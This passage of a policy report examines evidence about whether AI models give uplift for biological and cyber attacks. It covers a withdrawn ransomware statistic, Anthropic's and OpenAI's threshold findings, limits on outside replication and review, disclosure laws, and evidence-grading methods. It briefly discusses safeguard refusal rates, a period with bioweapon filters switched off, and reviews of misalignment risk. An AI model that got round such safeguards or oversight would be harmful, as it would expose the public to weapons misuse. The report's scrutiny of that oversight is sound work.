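Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but said the bad news was that these efforts were voluntary. US policy does not require developers to check their models for biological risks of this kind. Public knowledge of misuse therefore depends largely on which companies choose to look for it and publish what they find.

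### The withdrawn ransomware statistic

Anthropic at least had records of what people asked its models to do. A widely repeated figure about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had no such basis. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024.

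The paper counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups it classified as AI users. It then treated every attack by those groups as an AI attack. If a group had used a chatbot once to polish an email, all its attacks would have counted as AI attacks, even those that involved no AI.

The 80.83% comes entirely from eight groups. The largest, LockBit, accounts for 815 attacks, so if its classification is wrong, the share falls to 52%. The evidence for some of the classifications was poor. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page with "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. A prediction about 2025 is not evidence about attacks in the previous two years. Siegel and colleagues also give WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017, long before criminals had chatbots that could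 write working code.

The figure still reached security professionals in September 2025, when Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 80% of the attacks and that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". The original paper's wording was that the attacks came from groups using AI. Sivesind turned this into a claim about the attacks themselves, as the paper's own summary had already done.

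Specialists objected in public that autumn. Pivot to AI's *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025) quotes Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, as saying that the paper offered no evidence that they used AI and cited CISA reports that never mentioned AI. Pivot to AI adds that Safe Security, where two of the four authors worked, was using the paper to promote its AI security product. MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper, almost seven months after its publication. MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

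The true share of ransomware attacks that use AI is unknown, and the withdrawal does not mean that it is low. Finding it would require evidence from individual attacks, such as a group's own files or its conversations with a model.

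## Developers' risk findings and whether outsiders can check them

Threat reports describe misuse after it has happened. Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge what the model might let people do, and publishes that judgement in a system card. The same developer owns the model, chooses the tests and holds nearly all the evidence.

### From test scores to a finding

A developer starts by setting capability thresholds in its safety policy. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons:

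- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to use without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

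Nobody can test either threshold directly, because the test would be an attempt to build a weapon. Anthropic therefore uses substitute tasks and decides what score on each would be notable. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of its current model, reports three kinds of automated test related to CB-1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the notable score was 0.80. It scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the notable score was the experts' average, which leading models passed long ago. On a DNA design test, it met every criterion for one of ten targets, when even the "low concern" level required all ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work.

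Anthropic concluded from these results and its experts' opinions that the model "may cross" CB-1. No formula connects the scores to that conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) calls such assessments "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the next model's card, but accepts that most of the resulting decisions are good. Judgement also matters more as tests saturate. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

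The last step is to add safeguards and judge the remaining risk. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the risk from known weapons low but not negligible, given its filters, access controls and security measures. "Low risk" therefore describes the model with its protections working. Without them, the same model might provide a great deal of uplift.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic described the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it had neither confirmed uplift nor ruled it out. OpenAI reasoned similarly that July when it treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5 a few weeks later.

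A finding that uplift cannot be ruled out can rest on weaker evidence than a finding that uplift exists. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards unless a trial excludes a fivefold improvement. In the invented radio trials from the start of this report, the hard-repair data do not show that the model helps, but the company must still add safeguards because the data cannot exclude a fivefold effect. The easy-repair data do show uplift, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is 2.6, below the fivefold threshold, so the company does not add safeguards.

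Acting on the weaker evidence can still be right. If a model has a one in ten chance of providing dangerous help, safeguards are worth having whenever their drawbacks amount to less than a tenth of the harm they would prevent if the danger were real, even though the model probably provides no such help.

Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it notes some uncertainty. "Limited" is a stronger claim than it sounds because, like OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" in 2024, it sets an upper bound that the evidence has to support.

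Precaution can also limit what the public learns about uplift. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says that once suitable safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also says that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Both are sensible ways to use scarce testers, but they mean the company can decide whether to add safeguards without ever determining how much uplift there is. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise says that it is "treating" three new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Readers should not count each such finding as new evidence of uplift, because a long series of them shows only that developers have repeatedly been cautious.

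### The harder finding on novel weapons

For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold. Supporting that claim requires evidence strong enough to rule out the danger. The company cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, badly calibrated technical advice and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None gave a 4, and the median among the biology experts was 2.

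One exercise points partly the other way. Anthropic again paired biologists with experienced users of its model, this time to plan a crop's defence against an imaginary disease. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is some evidence that a model can replace specialist knowledge, although there were only five teams and the specialists were not among the handful of world leaders that CB-2 describes.

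The finding also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, records that the threshold used to be about assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and now requires the model to be a functional substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that it narrows the threshold to only one of the routes to a novel weapon.

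The change appeared in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in late May 2026, and it mattered within weeks. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The same summary says that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The two statements are consistent under the new wording, because a model can provide that uplift without replacing a world-leading specialist. They would have been much harder to reconcile under the old wording, at least if the uplift extended to novel weapons, which the summary does not specify.

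Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to sensitive biology research on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A forum post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, concludes from this that companies now make many real decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes keeping the existing red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Outsiders could then see a model approaching a red line, although a company could reword a warning level as easily as it reworded CB-2.

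### The current models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again found that it did not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the results of planning exercises on bacteriophages and rare earths. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model; their estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. These figures are guesses rather than measurements, like the time savings in the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.

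Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, nobody can tell how close 15 days is to the threshold, even with all the raw data.

In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, the first of its GPT-6 models, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the level above High. In 2025, OpenAI had responded to similar doubt about biological uplift from ChatGPT Agent by adding more safeguards at launch. The Astra delay shows that OpenAI took the possibility of critical capability seriously, but it does not demonstrate that capability, just as the 2025 decision did not demonstrate biological uplift.

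### Rerunning the test

The most direct way to check a finding is to have someone else repeat the test, but with a closed model, outsiders often cannot get the version that the company tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Anyone who repeated a biology test on Fable would mainly be testing its safeguards. For many of its exercises with human participants, Anthropic used another version, which was trained not to refuse and which it does not release. Once a company withdraws an old model, outsiders cannot repeat any test on it.

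The Mythos 5.1 card is inconsistent about which version of the model Anthropic tested. The summary says that all the evaluations used the final version, but a few pages later Anthropic says that the human exercises and several of the automated scores came from an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic considers that version representative, and it may be, but an outsider who trusted the summary would try to reproduce those results on the wrong model.

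Another obstacle is that test-makers keep questions secret, to prevent leaks or because the content is hazardous. Even with the same questions, small technical changes can alter the result. Anthropic recently updated its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test:

| Model | Score with the old software | Score with the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

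The update reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic does not think the differences are meaningful, which is reasonable. So an outsider whose score differed from a published one by four points would not have refuted the published score.

Testing by invitation avoids some of these problems. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release with the biological filters switched off, and kept control of its own methods. It still depended on OpenAI for access, and says the version it reported on "was stated to be" representative of the launch model, which it could not confirm until the release.

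After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe prompts. OpenAI wrote in its July card that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The 66% refusal rate does not disprove this, because OpenAI can also monitor accounts and ban users, and it may have strengthened the filters between the limited and general releases. But the refusal rate gives officials a more specific question to ask than OpenAI's general assurance does.

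Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone with enough computing power can run the published version for as long as they like. But the developer cannot withdraw a published model if a check finds that it is dangerous.

### Reanalysing the data

People who cannot repeat a study may still find mistakes in how others interpreted it. The reanalysis of Active Site's laboratory trial succeeded because the researchers could consult participants' notebooks. System cards rarely provide comparable records. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could at least look at sample questions from the benchmarks, but the companies gave too little information about the other tests for readers to work out what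 a score meant.

Studies with people are the most relevant to uplift, but developers publish few of them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited one of seven developers with a human trial. That count left out Meta's 2024 hacking trial and is now out of date. Anthropic has since published human exercises for several more models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supplied models for Active Site's trial. Developers now cooperate more with outside trials, but Anthropic still appears to be the only one of the seven that regularly publishes human studies alongside its releases.

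Outsiders can assess a developer's risk finding from published material alone, as a group called MCNAIR did with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. MCNAIR agreed that the model probably falls short, but it criticised the strength of the evidence, starting with how much of the case depended on the judgement of very few experts.

Two of the three chemistry experts gave ratings equivalent to a 3 on Anthropic's scale and the third gave a 0, so the median is 3 and the average is 2. Dropping the third expert raises the average to 3, and dropping either of the others lowers it to 1.5. No statistical method can recover a reliable answer from three opinions that differ this much. It would help to know what the third expert asked, and whether the model failed or the expert used it badly.

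MCNAIR also questioned a test in which the model designed genetic sequences for a given function. Anthropic compared the model's score with those of 57 people working in machine learning and biology, who could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, which cost about $50. MCNAIR estimates from typical wages that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may understate the model's ability, which would make it easier to conclude that the model falls short of CB-2.

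Budgets can be compared by amount of text as well as by cost. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, far more than anyone could read or write in three hours, so by that measure the model had the advantage. It matters more whether the model was still improving when its budget ran out, as Mythos Preview was in the UK institute's simulated network attack. MCNAIR asks Anthropic to publish scores at several budgets, which would show this without revealing anything hazardous.

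Developers have good reason to withhold some data. In a weapons planning trial, the data are the participants' plans, which are too hazardous to post online. With very small groups, releasing each person's answers might also identify the participants. Both reasons are weaker for exercises on harmless subjects. Anthropic could probably share the crop-defence plans and the graders' marks with outside scientists, who could then check whether generalists did as well as specialists.

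### Inspecting unpublished evidence

An outsider can also examine confidential evidence and publish a verdict without publishing the evidence. This is the only kind of check that works for truly dangerous material. The clearest example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR saw unpublished material as well as the report, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. The review covers automated research, so its verdict does not apply to Anthropic's findings on biology, but it shows that a reviewer who depends on a developer for access can still publicly disagree with that developer.

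Biology has had less of this scrutiny. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. Drawing on SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report, MCNAIR suggests that the reviewer in such an assessment needs to see all the unpublished data behind the finding, be able to ask follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusion. SecureBio has the expertise, but it also has a stake in the field because Anthropic uses its tests.

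Risk reports cover all of a company's models at once, and Anthropic publishes them separately from its system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised some of the same concerns as human critics. But a company's own model is no substitute for an independent reviewer. Mowshowitz also reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could request an outside review of the report but had not.

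An outside reviewer would need to check the safeguards as well as the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic itself disclosed. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

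Anthropic's conclusion that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk is plausible. But staff mostly read conversations that the company's own model had flagged, so they would have missed any misuse that the model failed to flag. Nobody outside the company could have known that the filters were off. An independent reviewer could now check this conclusion by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

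Companies also decide what to remove from the public versions of their reports. In its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted text that it thought would help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets. It planned to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This is useful because readers can judge a redaction only if someone independent has seen the removed text.

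### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance

A finding that a model falls below a risk threshold can let its developer release it without burdensome safeguards. The burden is partly commercial, because filters also block legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may have barely weakened protection against real misuse, but it shows that customers put pressure on any safeguard, and therefore on the finding that justifies it.

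Developers can also benefit from alarming findings. A model that is "too dangerous to release" sounds powerful, which is why Garrity suspected that Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were marketing. Warnings can also influence rules. Anthropic has published a proposal for regulating large developers that lists biological weapons first among the risks it would cover, so evidence of biological uplift strengthens its case. Forkast, a technology news site, argues that the company's biology restrictions suit its regulatory interests. But Forkast also reports in the same article that the White House's AI framework, completed in August 2026, exempts open-weight models from federal security review. Anthropic's warnings had therefore not burdened its free competitors under that framework, if that was the aim.

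A warning is more credible when the company gives something up to act on it, as OpenAI presumably did by delaying Astra. Keeping a model private is less clearly a sacrifice. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release the more capable model it calls Model 2, but it could still use that model for its own research. One analyst told Axios that a company could pull ahead if it kept advancing internally while its rivals slowed down.

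Incentives can also influence what happens after a test. Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold, even if it had not. If he is right, companies may make good decisions, but their published thresholds do not reliably predict them. Officials who rely on a threshold should therefore ask whether the developer reworded it after training the model.

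A developer's motive to misstate a risk is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't prove that the developer's finding is false. The same company can have reasons to exaggerate a risk and to minimise it at the same time.

### What the law requires

Laws in three US states and the European Union now limit how much developers can withhold. The state laws' main duties apply to the largest developers of the most capable models.

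| Law | Main disclosure | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A public safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model | None required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A public safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | State oversight |
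| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act (Commission enforcement powers since August 2026) | Risk assessments and serious incidents, mostly reported to regulators | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |

California's law applies most directly to uplift claims, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator could later see what a company knew when it called a risk low.

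Incident-reporting rules are less useful for this purpose. California allows 15 days for most reports and New York allows 72 hours, but both mainly cover events such as actual harm, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. A planning trial with a worrying result would probably not count as an incident.

The European system gives regulators more access than the public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks. Those that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the Commission detailed reports on each model, and in most cases must use independent evaluators. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could inspect a trial of hazardous planning without publishing the plans, but everyone else would have to rely on its account.

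None of these laws appears to require a trial with people, a particular baseline or a minimum number of experts. A developer could comply with all four and still base a finding about chemical weapons on the opinions of three experts. Illinois's audits could expose such weak evidence if the auditors examine how the company reached its findings. If they check only whether the company followed its own framework, a developer can loosen a threshold before the audit and pass by meeting the looser one.

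## Standards of evidence a non-specialist can apply

Disclosure laws set no minimum quality for evidence of uplift, so officials have to judge the evidence themselves. They can do much of this without technical training, because the flaw in most weak claims is in the comparison, not in the biology or the code. Seven questions cover the usual problems.

| Question | A good answer | What a bad answer should do |
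|---|---|---|
| Who did what task, with which model and safeguards, compared with what, by how much, and when? | One or two sentences containing all six parts | Put the claim aside until someone fills the gaps |
| Did anyone test people? | Yes, people like those the claim is about, with and without the model | Treat the result as evidence of the model's ability only |
| Did both groups have the same time, tools and motivation? | The model was the only difference | Work out which way the unfairness pushes the result, and allow for it |
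| How wide is the confidence interval? | Every value in it would lead to the same decision | Treat the size of the effect as unknown |
| Did the researchers choose the main outcome in advance? | Yes, and a dated record shows it | Treat the result as a lead for the next study |
| Who else could check it? | Named outsiders saw the data and were free to disagree | Keep confidence at moderate or below, however good the study sounds |
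| How old is the model? | A few months, with a note of what has changed since | Discount reassuring findings heavily and alarming ones less |

A bad answer should lower confidence in the claim, whether the claim is that the model provides uplift or that it doesn't. If a study that found no uplift turns out to be badly run, officials know less than they thought, but they have not learned that the model is dangerous.

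### What the published standards ask for

Several published standards cover these questions in more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item version. GRADE is a system for rating how much confidence a body of medical evidence deserves. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to fund the Active Site trial, publishes guidance for developers. No title in its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, mentions uplift studies, so its advice on them comes from broader documents.

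Medical reviewers also begin by asking exactly what the claim is. *Core GRADE 1 overview of the Core GRADE approach* (2025) tells them to define the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, which correspond to the people, model, baseline and task in an uplift claim. The date matters less in medicine, because a drug does not usually change during a trial. STREAM also requires developers to describe the threat they have in mind, including the type of attacker and the route to harm.

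Policymakers can check whether anyone tested people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three approaches to assessment. Developers can compare a new model with an older one, test for a particular skill that attackers lack, or simulate a large part of an attack, for example by giving novices a harmless version of the work with and without the model. A simulation with people measures uplift most directly. But officials may not need one if the new model scores consistently lower than a model that developers have already judged safe without safeguards, because the new model then probably adds little risk.

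If a study tested people, officials should ask how closely the participants resemble the people the claim is about. STREAM's appendix on uplift studies warns that staff at AI companies may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know the subject too well.

An unfair comparison can bias the result in either direction. If the group with the model had more time, uplift will look too large, and if the other group secretly used a chatbot at home, it will look too small. Training can also bias the result because lessons in using AI may teach something about the task, so the appendix suggests giving them to both groups. STREAM requires a developer that compares a model with human experts to report how much time the experts had, what tools they could use and how they were rewarded for doing well.

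The quickest way to use a confidence interval is to check the end that is worse for the claim, which is the lower end for "the model helps" and the upper end for "the model adds nothing important". If the claim still holds there, it passes the test. CONSORT requires researchers to report how many people they analysed in each group and the effect with its interval. When the outcome is success or failure, they must give both the absolute and the relative difference. If a developer offers only a ratio of success rates, an official can ask how many people tried and how many succeeded in each group, because a statistician can work out the interval from those four numbers.

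Planning the analysis in advance matters because researchers who measure enough outcomes will probably find an effect by luck. Suppose a model has no effect and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and anyone who reports only that one will seem to have made a discovery. Under the CONSORT reporting guidelines, researchers should state when they registered the trial, where to find their analysis plan, and any important changes they made later, with reasons. A change isn't always suspicious. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered a pass mark before they knew which participants had used a model.

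STREAM asks developers which results would have led them to a higher risk rating, and whether they told a credible outsider in advance. Answers would have addressed Mowshowitz's complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. STREAM also asks how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether any notable disagreements arose, which officials might not think to ask.

Findings of no uplift go out of date faster than findings of uplift. If people did much better with a 2025 model than with a search engine, they can probably do at least as well with a 2026 model, unless its safeguards stop them. A 2025 finding of no uplift is much weaker evidence about 2026 models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating some results as valid only for a limited time, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. STREAM asks developers to forecast how performance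 might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they are releasing the weights.

### Where the standards fit badly

STREAM and CONSORT are standards for how well a study is reported, not how well it was done. A developer can meet every STREAM criterion with badly flawed tests, as long as it describes them fully. Hopewell and colleagues likewise warn against using CONSORT to assess quality. So "STREAM-compliant" means only that outsiders have enough information to look for problems.

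The checklists are still worth asking for. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 medical trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items, although this cannot prove the checklist was the cause. Outsiders can also fill in a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist that did not exist when the developers wrote them.

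STREAM's main criteria are for benchmarks, and its advice on trials with people is only preliminary. CONSORT covers trials with people but was designed for medicine. For instance, it says a trial report should state who did not know which group each participant was in. In an uplift trial, researchers can hide group assignments from graders and analysts, but participants always know whether they have a chatbot.

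Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, sort the problems that their 16 interviewees described into nine kinds. They judge that the usual remedies from other fields still work for four of them. Remedies exist but are inadequate for another four: finding a suitable comparison group, stopping AI help from reaching that group, dealing with differences in people's skill with AI, and allowing for what participants expect the AI to do. The ninth problem, that the model can change while the study is running, has little precedent. However, CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, does require researchers to report what each group actually received. For an AI trial, that should mean listing every version of the model and the dates it was available.

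Secrecy causes a more serious conflict. CONSORT calls for enough detail about what each group received for others to repeat the trial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or sharing them only with trusted experts. A trial of weapons planning cannot satisfy both. Under STREAM's compromise, developers can leave hazardous details out of a public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

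The Forum's brief says that developers should generally publish the participants' background, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. An official who asks for these is requesting only what the industry's own guidance says to disclose.

The brief also accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level when a model crosses a threshold. It adds that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The most alarming findings may therefore come with the least public evidence. That lack of evidence is no reason to believe or dismiss them. Officials can ask for a confidential briefing or a statement from someone independent who has seen the data.

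### Grading three claims

GRADE has four levels of confidence: high, moderate, low and very low. At "high", reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At "very low", they think it is probably substantially different, according to definitions reprinted in *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a medical review. Another review, *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials*, explains how reviewers reach a rating. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

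- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- wide intervals
- studies that disagree with one another
- evidence that bears only indirectly on the question
- a likelihood that some results went unpublished

Readers can raise their confidence in a finding if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

If applied strictly, GRADE would rate the evidence for almost every claim about real attacks as low or very low, because it is always indirect and unpublished results are common. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely ever to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Even a well-run randomised trial could therefore drop two levels, from high to low. GRADE also has no obvious place for tests of a model working alone, which provide most of the evidence about hacking.

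It helps to decide first which claim is being rated, which *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls choosing the target. The same trial can justify moderate confidence that novices scored better on a quiz but very low confidence that they could carry out an attack. The ratings below are informal judgements that use GRADE's four levels.

| Claim | Confidence as worded | A version the evidence supports | Confidence in that version |
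|---|---|---|---|
| "Novices are four times more accurate" | Low | With 2025 models, novices got about 12 more written biology questions right in every 100 | Moderate |
| "Models gave no uplift in the laboratory" | Low | Mid-2025 models did not enable many more novices to complete the core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | High |
| "This model is a leap in hacking" | Low | Claude Mythos Preview was some months ahead of the trend at writing exploits | Moderate |

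The first claim misreads the odds ratio in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. The gain was large, and its interval excluded no effect by a wide margin. This supports the narrower version of the claim, but only ten people answered the short questions.

The claim of "no uplift in the laboratory" is too strong, because the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. The narrower claim that there was no large percentage-point gain deserves high confidence, because the trial was randomised, had a registered main outcome and excluded a gain of that size. This rating applies only to the models in the trial, and the same claim about the models of late 2026 would deserve very low confidence.

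The claim of "a leap in hacking" rates low because it is vague. The evidence is better for exploiting flaws than for finding them, and a claim limited to exploits rates moderate. Epoch AI's estimate for exploits is ahead of trend even at the lower end of its interval, but it depends partly on a handful of tests. A claim about how much the model helps amateurs would rate very low because nobody has published a trial of this.

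Other people might grade these claims differently. An official can have two colleagues rate a claim separately and then compare their reasons, as the review of participant retention did. If the two disagree, the developer probably hasn't clearly answered one of the seven questions.

### Deciding what to do

Officials need more than a confidence rating to decide what to do. Reviewers using GRADE first rate the evidence, then weigh benefits, harms and costs before recommending anything. Officials can do the same by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the claim is true.

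Suppose officials have weak evidence that a new closed model would help people carry out an attack, and they think there is a 5% chance that the claim is true. They can estimate the harm by combining uplift with the number of people likely to try, a method the Frontier Model Forum describes. Say there is one serious attempt every five years, the model would add two percentage points to its chance of success, and a successful attack would cost $100 billion. If the claim is true, the model adds an average of $400 million of harm a year (0.2 × 0.02 × $100 billion). These numbers are invented, and the Forum says there is no agreed way to estimate the real ones.

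The officials are considering two precautions. One is a six-month filter that would block half the added harm. The other is a permanent ban that would prevent 90% of it over ten years, but would also deprive people of a useful product.

| | Six-month filter | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 million | $600 million |
| Harm prevented if the claim is true | $100 million | $3.6 billion |
| Expected benefit at a probability of 5% | $5 million | $180 million |
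| Probability at which it breaks even | 3% | about 17% |

At 5%, only the filter is worth its cost, even though the ban could prevent 36 times as much harm. Weak evidence can justify a cheap step because little is lost if the claim is false.

A reversible measure has extra value because officials can change course when they learn more. Suppose new evidence raises the probability to 20%. The ban would now prevent an expected $720 million of harm for $600 million, a gain of $120 million. But officials could instead use the filter for six months, spend $2 million on a trial, and ban the model only if the trial confirmed the danger. If the trial gave a clear answer, the expected gain would be about $585 million. Almost all the difference comes from avoiding the cost of a ban if the model is harmless, which has an 80% chance of being true. A real trial might take longer or end without a clear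 answer, which would make waiting less valuable.

### Why open weights change the sum

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer needs stronger evidence of safety before doing it. Suppose the probability is again 5%, and waiting six months for a trial would cost users $30 million in lost benefits.

If the developer releases a closed model now and the trial later finds a danger, it can tighten the safeguards. The expected harm in the meantime is $10 million (5% of $200 million), so waiting isn't worth the $30 million cost. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back or tighten the safeguards later. If no equally capable open model would otherwise have appeared for two years, the expected harm from publishing is $40 million (5% of $800 million). Waiting is then worth the cost, and the developer can still publish the weights if the trial is reassuring.

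Righetti uses similar reasoning in his essay for METR, which proposes twice-yearly laboratory trials. He excludes irreversible releases, cases where the stakes are intolerably high, and cases where the wait for the next trial is too long.

The result depends heavily on what other developers do. If a rival would publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, waiting would prevent only about $7 million of expected harm and would no longer be worthwhile. But every developer could make the same argument, and then nobody would wait. This is the boiling frog problem again, and it is a reason to set a common rule for open releases instead of deciding on each one separately.

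### Whether this reasoning can justify anything

Critics can object that calculations like these would justify almost any restriction. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1,000 trillion has an expected cost of $1 billion, and someone could invent similar figures for a textbook, a search engine or a biology degree. Nobody can test a probability of one in a million, and the official who makes it up doesn't bear the loss of the research that the restriction prevents.

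The objection is right about calculations of expected harm that rest on an untestable probability, but officials can guard against those. They should count only the harm that a model adds to what people could already do, which rules out most arguments against textbooks and search engines. They should also count the unlikely disasters that blocking a model might cause, such as delaying a vaccine during a pandemic or leaving a serious software flaw unfixed. A one-in-a-million risk could then justify either imposing a ban or lifting one. When the result depends on such guesses, the calculation cannot settle the matter, and officials should choose steps that are worth taking at probabilities they can defend.

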